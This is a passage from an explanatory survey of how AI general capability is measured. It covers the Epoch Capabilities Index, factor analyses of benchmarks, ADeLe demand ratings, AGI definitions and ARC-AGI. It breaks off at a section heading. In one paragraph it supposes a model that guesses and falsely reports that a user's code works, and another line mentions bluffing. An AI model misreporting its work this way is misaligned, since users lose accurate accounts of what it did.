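Here C is the model's capability (its value on the index) and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. The S-shaped function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%.

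Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 0.1 and a model is 10 points above its difficulty. Then α(C − D) is 1, and the expected score is 1/(1 + e<sup>−1</sup>), or 73%. A model 10 points below would be expected to get 27%. Real slopes differ a good deal. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4:

| Model's value on the index | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
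|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

The steeper benchmark is better at separating models whose ability is near its difficulty, but it is less useful for models far above or below that level, because they all score close to 100% or 0%.

Because the sets of models tested on different benchmarks overlap, the index can compare models that have no benchmark in common. If every slope is 0.1 and Model A scores 73% on an easy benchmark and 50% on a medium one, the medium benchmark must be 10 points harder. Model B never took the easy benchmark but scores 73% on the medium one, which puts it 10 points above Model A. The formula then predicts that Model B would score 88% on the easy benchmark. The real calculation estimates the values for all models and benchmarks together, matching the known scores as closely as possible.

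Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so the scale needs fixed points. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. For every other model, it reports a range of plausible values, which describes that model's position relative to these two.

### How well one number works

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) introduced the method behind the index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible pairs of model and benchmark had no score. They acknowledge that a single number can't fully describe a model's capabilities, and say they chose it for simplicity.

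The formula still predicted scores fairly well, accounting for 81% of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 40 results. It also tracked an outside measure, the evaluator METR's estimates of how long a task models can complete, better than most individual benchmarks did.

The prediction errors also show differences between models that the index leaves out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models scored below the prediction and Gemini models scored above it. Someone choosing a model to work with photographs might care more about these differences than about a few points of overall capability.

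The choice of benchmarks also affects the index. Ho and colleagues think their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. They also point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, although the questions would be the same.

They suggest extending the method to several abilities. With two, the formula could be

score = σ(a₁C₁ + a₂C₂ − d),

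where C₁ and C₂ are the model's two abilities, a₁ and a₂ are the benchmark's weights for them, and d is its difficulty. Suppose C₁ is spatial reasoning and C₂ is scientific knowledge. One model could then lead on visual puzzles and another on chemistry, which the single-number version doesn't allow.

Comparing models with people shows why it might be necessary to measure more than one ability. Most people find simple visual puzzles easy but do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. No single scale can rank both groups correctly on both tests. But estimating several abilities requires much more data. When most of the scores are missing, quite different sets of abilities can fit the known scores equally well, and the analyst has to choose between them by adding assumptions, for example that each new model in a family is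 usually better than the previous one.

### A scale without a natural unit

The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the data show which of two models is better but not by how much. The S-shaped curve determines the distances between models on the index, and Epoch AI chose that curve because it is conventional. With a slope of 0.1, rises from 50% to 73% and from 88% to 95% each count as 10 points, but nothing in the scores shows that these improvements are equal.

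The essay compares the index to IQ. Test designers define the steps from 85 to 100 and from 130 to 145 as equal, but the two steps may not represent the same increase in intelligence. Similarly, other curves would fit the benchmark data about as well and keep the models in the same order, but would change some of the gaps between them. According to the essay, the broad picture would still hold, since the index correlates at about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the models.

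The more serious problem is that researchers design new benchmarks to suit the models of the day. If new benchmarks cover increasingly narrow ranges of ability, scores on them will rise quickly even when models improve slowly. Researchers can use the formula to distinguish narrower benchmarks from faster improvement only if they assume that every benchmark follows the same curve apart from its difficulty and slope. Without that assumption, they can use the scores to rank the models but not to measure how far apart they are.

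This affects claims about the speed of progress, which are considerably less certain than the ranking of models. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved almost twice as fast after spring 2024 as before. The essay suggests that a change in the benchmarks could have contributed to this acceleration. The detection method also reported an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in simulations that had none.

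### One cause or many

Krakauer distinguishes two meanings of general intelligence. Psychometric *g* is the statistical fact that scores on different tests correlate. Psychological *g* is the claim that they correlate because people use a single capacity on all the tests. Someone can accept the first and reject the second. A consumer price index, for example, summarises the prices of bread, rent and petrol without causing any of them to rise.

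Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the correlations between benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it improves performance on every task. In the "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, and developers have to work on each one separately, which they do because their customers want models that are good at everything.

Benchmark scores can have a strong first component whether models have one general ability or several separate abilities that improve together. If children aged 5 to 15 were tested on reading, arithmetic and the long jump, all three scores would correlate because older children do better at everything, and one component would account for most of the variance. But nobody would expect extra reading lessons to make a child jump further. Newer language models might likewise be better in every area because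 of separate improvements that have little to do with each other.

If the deep explanation is right, progress on familiar tasks will carry over to tasks that nobody trained for. It will carry over much less if the contingent explanation is right, and developers will have to work on each improvement separately.

AI systems have shown both narrow and general ability. DeepMind's AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else, whereas early language models beat many specialised systems after training only to predict text from the web. Benchmark scores might therefore correlate because of one underlying ability, or because developers train their models for many separate skills. Epoch AI sees slight evidence for the second explanation in Anthropic's models, which didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics when the company focused on coding. It considers developers' heavy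 spending on specialised training data to be stronger evidence, but that data might also improve performance on other tasks, so the spending doesn't settle the question.

One possible test is to check whether a benchmark that measures something unusual correlates with the first component, but outsiders can seldom tell what is unusual for a given model.

Haznitrama and colleagues come close to such a test with NeuroCognition, a set of three tests adapted from ones psychologists use with patients. Across ten models, the combined score correlated at 0.86 with the average of standard benchmarks, as the deep explanation would predict. But one part of it, a set of pattern-completion picture puzzles, correlated at only 0.09. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. Models also generally did worse when a test used images, so the low correlation may reflect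 their vision as much as their reasoning.

### Does release date explain the factor?

The example of the children suggests comparing models of the same age. Krakauer did this with 19 models and five benchmarks. The first component initially accounted for 90% of the variance. When he removed the part of each score that a straight-line trend over time could predict, the share fell to 77%. All ten correlations between benchmarks were still positive. Release date therefore explains some of the general factor, but apparently not most of it.

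Krakauer also divided the models into periods and analysed four benchmarks within each: MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), GSM8K, MATH (competition problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks).

| Period | Models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| After September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

He interprets the fall as a sign of specialisation. He argues that in the first period, all the companies took the same approach of training larger models on more data. Later their approaches began to diverge, and some released reasoning models.

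The last figure is weak evidence because four models are too few for any significance test, as Krakauer acknowledges. When he pooled the periods and added models one at a time, the first component's share never fell below 90%. Parallel analysis found no second factor in any of the seven groupings he could test. The comparison between the first two periods is more reliable. With a fifth benchmark of graduate-level science questions included, the share fell from 92% to 77%, but each figure comes from only seven models.

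Saturation might explain part of the decline. Small gaps near the top of a benchmark are largely due to luck, and luck on one test doesn't correlate with luck on another. The first component would then shrink even if the models were no more specialised than before.

Krakauer also concludes that, beneath the general factor, gains in one area come at the expense of another. After he removed the first component, most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. But removing an average produces negative correlations automatically, because a model that is above its own average on one test has to be below it on others. For five equally correlated benchmarks, the expected correlation is −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25, almost exactly what he found. Two pairs were still clearly positively correlated, MATH with the science questions and GSM8K with HumanEval, which suggests that some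 benchmarks share something beyond general ability.

### Does size explain the factor?

Kearns suggests instead that a general factor might simply be an indirect measure of size, because larger models tend to do better on most tasks. To investigate, he used results for 4,395 open-weight models on 19 sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark that includes logic puzzles, sarcasm and keeping track of moving objects.

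Ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the tasks' shared variance. Models with more parameters tended to score higher on this factor, and parameter count could account for 47% of the variation in those scores. Kearns concludes that the general factor is a proxy for scale.

His alternative, the structured capabilities model, puts size into the analysis explicitly. In simplified form it has two steps:

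ability = weight × log(number of parameters) + the model's own deviation

score = sum of (loading × ability) + error.

Kearns fits a statistical model in which a language model's size affects several abilities to different degrees, and those abilities affect its scores. Training data or methods can also make a language model better or worse than its size would predict. Before fitting the statistical model, Kearns transforms the scores to account for the S-shaped relationship between size and performance and for the marks a language model would get by guessing.

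The new analysis produced three substantial factors instead of one dominant factor. They account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance. The first is strongest on simple tasks, such as counting objects, and improves early as models grow. The second is strongest on sarcasm and judgements about causes, and improves later. The third covers tasks with many steps, such as following a series of swaps, and appears mainly in the largest models.

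Another of Kearns's results weakens this evidence that the general factor was only a side effect of size. When he transformed the scores but left size out, he got almost the same split, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so the transformation broke up the dominant factor and adding size made little difference. A more direct check also suggests that size doesn't fully explain the general factor. After he subtracted the effect of size from each task's scores, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still substantial.

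Kearns also tested whether the abilities he identified predict results on new tasks better than principal components do. He left out one task at a time and used the weaker 80% of results on it to predict the strongest 20%. His method had a smaller error on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the overall difference could easily be due to chance. Both methods predicted results much better than model size alone, so the scores contain information about ability that a parameter count doesn't.

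The general factor could reflect a real ability even if it correlated perfectly with model size, because making a model larger could increase its general ability.

### The choice of models and tests

The ADeLe Team, which prefers to define abilities in advance and rate how much of each a task demands, has the more basic objection that factor analysis relies on differences between models. If nearly all models have an ability, or nearly all lack it, the ability won't appear as a factor.

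Suppose that every model in a sample reads English perfectly. Reading will have no correlation with anything, because every model has the same score for it, even though none of them could answer any question without it. If the analyst adds a few models with poor English, a reading factor may appear. Similarly, an ability that no current model has could go undetected until the first model acquires it.

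Human populations change slowly, so psychologists can hope to find the same factors in different samples, but the population of language models changes every few months. The team also notes that psychologists spent decades assembling a varied range of tests, whereas analyses of language models use whatever benchmarks are available. They blame these two problems for the conflicting results, in which one study found three factors, another found one and a third found two. Analysts' different rules for deciding how many factors to keep must also have contributed.

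They make a similar complaint about the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose scale depends on which models and benchmarks it includes. Fixing two models' scores stops the whole scale from drifting, but new data can still change the other models' scores. The critics are promoting a rival method, though the problem they describe follows directly from the mathematics.

The general factor is still useful. It shows that many current benchmarks are largely redundant, which can save testers money. It also gives a reasonable first guess at how a model will score on another benchmark of the same kind, and a score far from that guess is a sign of specialisation, contamination or a faulty test. These uses don't depend on the factor being a single ability inside the model, and the evidence so far doesn't establish that it is one.

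A general factor can't reveal a trait that none of the pooled tests measures, because a model's score on the factor is a weighted sum of its benchmark scores. Two models could have identical scores in mathematics, coding and law but behave differently with users. One might ask a question when a request is unclear and admit when it can't find a proper fix for a user's code, while the other guesses and reports that everything works. They would still get the same factor score, however the three benchmarks were weighted. Models with the highest scores may also tend to be more helpful, but the only way to find out is to measure helpfulness separately.

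## Can ability be measured by rating what each task demands?

The ADeLe Team's alternative to factor analysis starts from the tasks instead of differences between models. A rater judges how much of each ability a question demands, and a model's ability is the level of demand at which it fails about half the time. This measure doesn't depend on which other models are tested, just as the height a high jumper clears on half their attempts doesn't depend on who else is competing.

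Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, applied this method to 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. They call the method ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels. They wanted to explain why a model fails a particular question and predict whether it will succeed on a new one. An average score is little help with either. For example, DeepSeek-R1 scored about 80% on questions from AIME, the high-school mathematics contest, but that figure doesn't show which questions it will get wrong.

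### The 18 rubrics

Each ability has a rubric, which here means a written guide for rating questions. It describes every demand level from 0 (none) to 5+ (very high) and gives three sample questions for each. The project's website, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, lists 18 rubrics:

- eleven for general abilities: attention and scanning, verbal comprehension, verbal expression, learning and abstraction, identifying relevant information, critical thinking, knowing the limits of one's knowledge, understanding other minds, logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and spatial reasoning;
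- five for knowledge: natural sciences, applied sciences, formal sciences, social sciences and everyday life;
- two for other features that affect difficulty: atypicality (how unlikely it is that the question has appeared online or in a textbook) and volume (how long a competent person would need).

The last two help separate ability from some of the distortions in ordinary scores. An exercise with ten simple additions, all of which have to be right, is harder than a single addition but requires no more skill at arithmetic, so it gets a higher rating for volume and the same rating for quantitative reasoning. A low rating for atypicality is a warning that a model may have memorised the answer. The researchers also calculate a question's unguessability, the chance that a guess will be wrong, which is 75% for four equally plausible options.

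For example, the levels in the rubric for knowledge of formal sciences, such as mathematics and statistics, correspond roughly to stages of education. The researchers noticed that about one person in 10<sup>l−1</sup> could answer a question at level l.

| Level | Knowledge needed | People expected to answer correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | – |
| 1 | Elementary school | Nearly everyone |
| 2 | Middle school | 1 in 10 |
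| 3 | High school | 1 in 100 |
| 4 | Undergraduate | 1 in 1,000 |
| 5+ | Graduate | 1 in 10,000 or fewer |

They then used the same proportions as a rule of thumb for the other rubrics, so that level 3 in logic would be about as demanding as level 3 in chemistry. They haven't checked these proportions by testing people, and some look wrong. One question asks how long a 4 cm by 6 cm picture will be after it is enlarged to a width of 10 cm. Human raters and GPT-4o both put this at level 2 for formal sciences, but surely more than one person in ten can work out that the answer is 15 cm.

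### From ratings to an ability level

The team took questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, most of them from 2024 conference papers. After the team removed faulty questions, 16,108 remained, and GPT-4o rated each one on all 18 rubrics, for a total of 289,944 ratings. The 15 models then answered the questions, and two language models graded the answers. The team left out tasks that called for long answers or had several valid ones, and questions on which the two graders disagreed. These exclusions make the grades more reliable but also remove most of the advice, drafting and explanation that people want from a helpful assistant.

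To measure a model's knowledge of natural sciences, the researchers use only the 3,785 questions on which no other rating is higher than the one for natural sciences. Otherwise a model might fail an easy chemistry question because its logic was hard. They plot the model's success rate at each level, fit an S-shaped curve, and read off the level at which the curve passes 50%. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, that level is 4.3. The model should therefore get slightly more than half of the level 4 questions right, and far more at level 2.

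This ability level is more stable than an average score. Llama got 62% of those 3,785 questions right. If a tester added 500 copies of the 699 questions at level 5, Llama's average would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level would stay the same, and so would its ability level of 4.3.

Zhou and colleagues describe such levels as completely independent of other models and tasks. The levels are independent of other models because each curve uses only one model's results. Their independence from the choice of questions is less certain, because another demand can be as high as the one being studied. For example, a model may fail a level 4 chemistry question because the question also requires level 4 logic. In the paper's supplement, the researchers acknowledge that the curves depend on how often high demands occur together in their collection.

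### From ratings to a prediction

The supplement gives a simple formula for combining a model's abilities with a question's ratings. For example, a four-option multiple-choice question about the acidity of a chemical solution might have ratings of 4 for natural sciences, 3 for quantitative reasoning and 1 for everything else. The model might have an ability of 2 in natural sciences and 4 in everything else.

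For each rubric, the formula subtracts the demand from the ability and turns the difference into a value between 0 and 1 with the same S-shaped function σ as the Epoch Capabilities Index. It then includes the chance of guessing correctly as a nineteenth value.

| | Ability | Demand | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural sciences | 2 | 4 | σ(−2) = 0.12 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 4 | 3 | σ(1) = 0.73 |
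| Each of the other 16 | 4 | 1 | σ(3) = 0.95 |
| Guessing | – | – | 0.25 |

Of the three kinds of average the researchers tried, the one that best separated successes from failures takes the fourth root of each value, averages the roots, and raises the result to the fourth power:

((0.12<sup>¼</sup> + 0.73<sup>¼</sup> + 16 × 0.95<sup>¼</sup> + 0.25<sup>¼</sup>) / 19)<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.81.

The formula gives a model with middle-school knowledge of chemistry an 81% chance of correctly answering a university-level chemistry question. If the question needed only elementary-school science, the chance would be 87%. The formula ranks the two questions correctly, but 81% is much too high, because the model has more than enough of the 16 other abilities and the formula lets them make up for its weak chemistry. The researchers themselves expect a model to fail if it is far below a question's demands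 on even one ability.

For their main results, they train a separate random forest on each model's past answers. A random forest is a standard statistical method that builds many decision trees, which sort questions using yes-or-no tests such as "is the rating for natural sciences above 3?" Suppose one tree puts the chemistry question in a group of 50 earlier questions, and the model got 6 of those right. That tree predicts a 12% chance of success, and the forest averages the predictions of all its trees.

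### What the benchmarks demand

To check whether a benchmark tests the ability it claims to test, Zhou and colleagues set two conditions. Its ratings for that ability should average at least 2 and vary widely (a standard deviation of at least 1), and its ratings for unrelated abilities should average below 2. None of the 20 benchmarks met both conditions. Several met the first only for abilities that their makers hadn't named:

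| Benchmark | What its makers say it tests | Where its demands are high and varied |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Service Examination | Logical reasoning | Knowledge of applied and social sciences |
| TimeQA | Reasoning about the timing of events | Everyday knowledge |
| SAT | Critical thinking, problem-solving, analysis | Atypicality |
| MedCalcBench | Medical calculation, extracting patient details | Attention and scanning |

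Some of these verdicts are harsh. Finding a patient's details in a long medical note takes attention and scanning, so MedCalcBench does test something its makers intended. The cut-offs are also arbitrary. A benchmark containing only very hard logic questions would fail the first condition because its ratings wouldn't vary.

The ratings are more convincing as an explanation of conflicting results. A 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen, which DeepSeek trained on answers from its larger R1 model, scored 90.5% on GSM8K but 13.3% on the hard half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems. Researchers have used both benchmarks to test reasoning, so someone could cite the same model as evidence that language models reason well or that they reason poorly. The model's ability was 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. A typical GSM8K problem demands far less, 2 in quantitative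 reasoning and 1 in logical reasoning, while a typical hard OlymMATH problem demands about 4, and sometimes 5.

The model also scored 59.1% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, slightly below its 61.8% on the easy half of OlymMATH. GPQA demands less reasoning than those problems but much more scientific knowledge. Its harder subset, GPQA Diamond, has somewhat lower ratings for reasoning than the full set. According to these ratings, a model could improve its GPQA score mainly by knowing more science, though developers often present GPQA scores as evidence of reasoning.

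The supplement applies the same analysis to the puzzles from "The Illusion of Thinking". Most of them demand only medium levels of reasoning, and the researchers attribute the models' collapse mainly to the greater volume of work in larger puzzles. This supports the view that the models failed because the puzzles took many small steps, not because they required harder thinking. But the ratings show a weakness in the method. River Crossing got high ratings for understanding other minds, apparently because its rules concern which characters can be left together. A solver could treat those rules as pure logic, so the rater may have responded to the story around the puzzle.

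### Size and written-out reasoning

Larger models scored higher mainly on knowledge. Models trained to write out long reasoning scored higher on logical and quantitative reasoning, abstraction and identifying relevant information. They also scored higher on understanding other minds, which surprised the researchers. Even a model with 7 billion parameters showed these gains.

The overall results show how much reasoning training can make up for size. The 14-billion-parameter model answered 70% of the questions correctly, and Llama 3.1 405B, which is almost 30 times larger, answered 68%. But the comparison wasn't controlled, because the two models come from different families and the reasoning models could write up to 16,384 tokens (words or parts of words) per answer, while the others were limited to 2,000.

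Increasing model size also brought diminishing returns. In both the Llama and DeepSeek families, the largest model was only slightly better than the second-largest on nearly all the abilities. Average scores often level off because a benchmark is nearly saturated, but the ability scale has no maximum, so saturation is a less likely explanation here.

### How well the ratings predict success

The researchers measured the accuracy of the predictions in two ways. Discrimination is the probability that a question the model got right had a higher predicted chance of success than one it got wrong. It is 0.5 for random guesses and 1 for perfect predictions. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual success rates.

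When the researchers tested the forests on new questions from familiar tasks, discrimination averaged 0.84, with more weight on the more accurate models, and calibration error was 0.01. A version of Llama trained to predict success from the text of the question discriminated equally well, but its calibration error was 0.04. The forests did better on unfamiliar material. When whole tasks were withheld from training, their discrimination was 0.81, compared with 0.79 for the Llama predictor and 0.74 for a simpler one that used only the average meaning of the words. When whole benchmarks were withheld, the forests fell to 0.75 and the other two predictors fell much further.

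The ADeLe Team has said the method is about 88% accurate on new tasks for models like GPT-4o. That figure appears to be GPT-4o's discrimination score of 0.88, which was measured on familiar tasks rather than new ones and is not a percentage of correct predictions.

In a tougher comparison in the supplement, the researchers had GPT-4o rate each question's overall difficulty from 1 to 5 without a rubric, and trained forests on that single number. They also tried using only some of the ratings.

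| Information used | Familiar tasks | Withheld tasks | Withheld benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 ratings and unguessability | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The six most useful of these | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| One rating of overall difficulty | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The full set of ratings was only about 0.05 better than a single guess at difficulty on withheld benchmarks, which are closest to the unfamiliar problems that matter for general reasoning. Six measures did almost as well as all 19. Detailed ratings clearly help, but these results are weak evidence that models have 18 separate abilities. In defence of the longer list, the researchers say that the most useful ratings differ between families of models, and that an ability that makes little difference now may matter for later models.

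### Human scales, a machine rater and old models

The list of abilities comes largely from research on people and animals. Zhou and colleagues left out some that make little sense for a language model, such as processing sounds, and they don't assume that people and models have the same mental structure. But each level still depends on how many people could answer a question, and a question that is hard for people may be easy for a model. For nearly every ability, models succeeded less often as the rating rose. The exception was spatial reasoning, where higher ratings didn't go with more failures among questions where it was the highest demand. The researchers attribute this to a shortage of such questions. The scale may also measure what people find hard about space, while models have trouble with something else.

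The ratings may also be unreliable because a language model, GPT-4o, produced them. To check them, five of the paper's authors rated a sample of 900 cases, with three people on each, and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with the final human ratings averaged 0.86, on an index where random ratings would score 0 and perfect agreement 1. The humans' agreement with each other before the discussion was 0.83. These are good figures, though people who helped to write the rubrics probably interpret them more consistently than outsiders would. GPT-4o also made some odd errors, such as giving a question about the results of fertilisation a 4 for applied sciences. The humans gave it 0, presumably because it is a question about biology.

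GPT-4o was also one of the models under test, and its results were the easiest to predict. This is probably not because it rated questions as hard when it couldn't answer them itself, since it was still the most predictable model when DeepSeek-V3 did the rating.

The age of the models is a more serious limitation. The most accurate of them, OpenAI's o1, dates from December 2024 and already answered 84% of the questions correctly. The collection has few good questions at level 5 or above, so ability levels over 5 come from extending the curve beyond the data. Predictions were also worse for o1, the strongest model. With DeepSeek-V3's ratings, discrimination on withheld benchmarks was 0.67 for o1, compared with 0.80 for GPT-4o. Current models are far stronger than o1, and measuring them would require new levels and much harder questions, which people would also find difficult to rate.

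The rubrics cover abilities, but helpfulness also depends on what a model tends to do. A model that can recognise the limits of its knowledge may still bluff. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) extends this work to such tendencies, which it calls propensities. It reuses the ADeLe rubrics, with a language model as the rater.

### Scoring models against a theory of human abilities

Another approach is to give models the kinds of tests psychologists give people. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They divide intelligence into ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception, and adapt human tests for each. The domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used account of human abilities based largely on correlations between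 people's test scores.

GPT-4 scored 27% on this scale and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both did well in areas that depend on knowledge but had severe weaknesses elsewhere, above all in storing long-term memories. ADeLe could not have detected this weakness, because it never requires a model to remember anything from one question to the next.

The total score is harder to interpret than the profile of scores across domains. People who are strong in one ability tend to be strong in the others, but a model can answer many chemistry questions correctly and still be unable to retain what a user told it last week. If the ten domains count equally, a model that stored no long-term memories could score 90%, although it would be a poor substitute for a colleague on a year-long project. Ilić and Gignac's results also suggest that the theory's groupings of abilities may not suit models.

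Google DeepMind's framework also starts from psychology and neuroscience. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose ten abilities, including attention, learning, memory, reasoning and metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking). They recommend testing each ability with tasks that developers haven't seen, giving the same tasks to a representative sample of adults, and reporting where a model falls in the range of human scores. This would supply the human data that ADeLe's levels lack. The framework is a plan, and many of the tests did not exist when Google published it. Google launched a public competition to build them (Burnell and Kelly, 2026).

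A human comparison group makes a score easier to understand, but the test may not measure the same thing in people and models. Suppose a model and a person both score at the 80th percentile on a memory test. The person had to remember a list of words, whereas the model may have had the list in its input the whole time.

### Tests adapted from neuropsychology

This problem affects NeuroCognition, the set of three tests by Haznitrama and colleagues. Neuropsychologists designed the original tests to isolate particular mental functions.

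- In Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of abstract reasoning, the solver works out which pattern completes a grid of three rows and three columns.
- In the spatial working memory test, the solver opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that cannot contain one.
- In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the solver matches cards by colour, shape or number without being told which rule applies. After five correct matches in a row the rule changes without warning.

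The card test gives higher scores for adapting quickly. The score for each rule is five divided by the number of guesses needed to make five correct matches in a row, so someone who needs eight guesses gets 5/8, or about 0.63.

The researchers tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and compared them with small groups of people (11 for the box and card tests, and nine for each text version of the matrices). The best models matched or beat people on text versions of all three tests but generally did worse with images. On the matrices, people did better with images, averaging about 81% in an earlier study, compared with about 44% on text. The text and image versions use different items, which may explain part of this gap.

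The box test changed most in the adaptation. A language model keeps no memory between turns except what is in its input, so the researchers gave it a record of all its earlier moves. They accept that this removes the need to hold information in mind, but argue that the test still measures the other part of working memory, using and updating that information. This argument is harder to accept given their results for people, who averaged 0.90 from memory and 0.98 when they could see their earlier moves, so their difficulty lay mostly in remembering. Several models scored close to zero on the harder image version even with the full record.

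The answer format also affected models more than people. On the text matrices, people scored 43% when they chose from eight options and 44% when they wrote the answer themselves. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 56% to 39%, while GPT-5 rose from 54% to 61%. The two models therefore seem about equally good at abstract reasoning when they choose from options, but GPT-5 seems much better when they have to write the answer.

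Haznitrama and colleagues try to address this by separating failures of the tested ability from failures of more basic skills. On the image versions of the box test, the stronger models' errors mostly came from losing track of which boxes could still contain a token, which is the kind of mistake the test is meant to detect. Weaker models more often chose boxes that did not exist or gave answers the researchers' software couldn't read. A low score from one of those models is evidence that it can't read the grid or follow the instructions, and doesn't measure its working memory.

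## Do tests made of unfamiliar problems measure general reasoning?

The neuropsychological tests that Haznitrama and colleagues adapted have been in use for decades, so a model's training data may include a good deal about them. François Chollet tries to avoid this problem by writing new puzzles and measuring how efficiently a solver works them out. He and his colleagues have released three sets since 2019 under the name ARC-AGI. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% in March 2026 to 100% in November. Both better reasoning and changes in how testers ran the models contributed to that rise.

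### Buying skill

Chollet (2019) argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that a machine's skill at a task is poor evidence of its intelligence, because its makers can raise that skill as much as they like by writing their own knowledge into the program or by training it on an unlimited supply of examples.

People can mistake a program's skill at chess for general intelligence because in a person that skill is evidence of it. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and the same ability to learn would help them in other subjects. A chess program's skill may instead come from its programmers' intelligence. Chollet concludes that no single task can demonstrate intelligence unless the task is itself to learn many new tasks.

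He accepts that a skill score is the right measure when people only want a particular task done. A firm that only needs its invoices sorted doesn't have to care how the software came to sort them. The score is much less useful for something like a personal assistant, which has to handle situations its makers didn't plan for.

### Efficiency as the measure

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. His formal version uses algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in something by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. In simplified form, the definition is

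intelligence = average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)].

Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the learner practised. Priors are the relevant knowledge the learner started with, and experience is the relevant information it took in while learning. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) expresses much the same idea in words, as the speed of acquiring skills divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure needed to acquire them.

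Suppose three players reach the same standard at a new card game, and the game has a difficulty of 6 in made-up units.

| Player | Priors | Experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quick learner | 1 | 2 | 6/3 = 2 |
| A slow learner | 1 | 11 | 6/12 = 0.5 |
| A program with most of the strategy built in | 9 | 3 | 6/12 = 0.5 |

The quick learner scores four times as high under the formula as either of the other two, one of which relied on practice and the other on built-in knowledge.

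Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real person or model, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. Chollet's benchmarks try to hold them constant. They limit experience by giving the solver very little to learn from, and priors by relying only on "core knowledge", the basic understanding of the world that people seem to have from birth or early infancy. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded with Mike Knoop, now runs the benchmarks. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) lists four kinds of core knowledge: that objects persist and collide, that shapes have properties such as symmetry and an inside, that things fall and bounce, and that some things pursue goals. If a puzzle requires only this knowledge, having read extensively should give a solver no advantage.

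Some people think the definition is too narrow. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, accepts that learning efficiently shows intelligence but doubts that this is all people ordinarily mean by the word. A doctor who uses forty years of experience to make a difficult diagnosis seems intelligent in the ordinary sense, but the formula counts that experience against her.

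### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, for example by filling in each enclosed area. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but uses rules with several steps, and people take about five minutes per puzzle.

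Results from the first competition suggest that prior knowledge can help on ARC-AGI-1, although the *ARC-AGI-3* paper states that it doesn't. The 2020 winning program solved about 20% of the private puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations, so its skill clearly depended on human knowledge.

Language models' scores on ARC-AGI-1 took four years to rise from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o, according to a statement by Chollet quoted in Willison (2024). In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which had trained on the public puzzles, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 had scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

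Systems built for the ARC-AGI-2 competition improved just as quickly. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports a best score of 24% in 2025, and a year later the best score was 91.25%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) also reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. A model that small can't do much else, so a middling score on ARC-AGI-2 doesn't require general ability.

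The foundation believes that developers' models have learned the format, whether or not anyone intended it. A model can invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful solutions, repeating this for millions of puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think provides some evidence. The puzzles reach a model as grids of digits, and the prompt doesn't say which colour each digit stands for. Yet in its written reasoning, Gemini called 3 green and 6 magenta, as ARC does. The model had clearly learned from ARC data, though this doesn't show how much that helped its score.

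### The games in ARC-AGI-3

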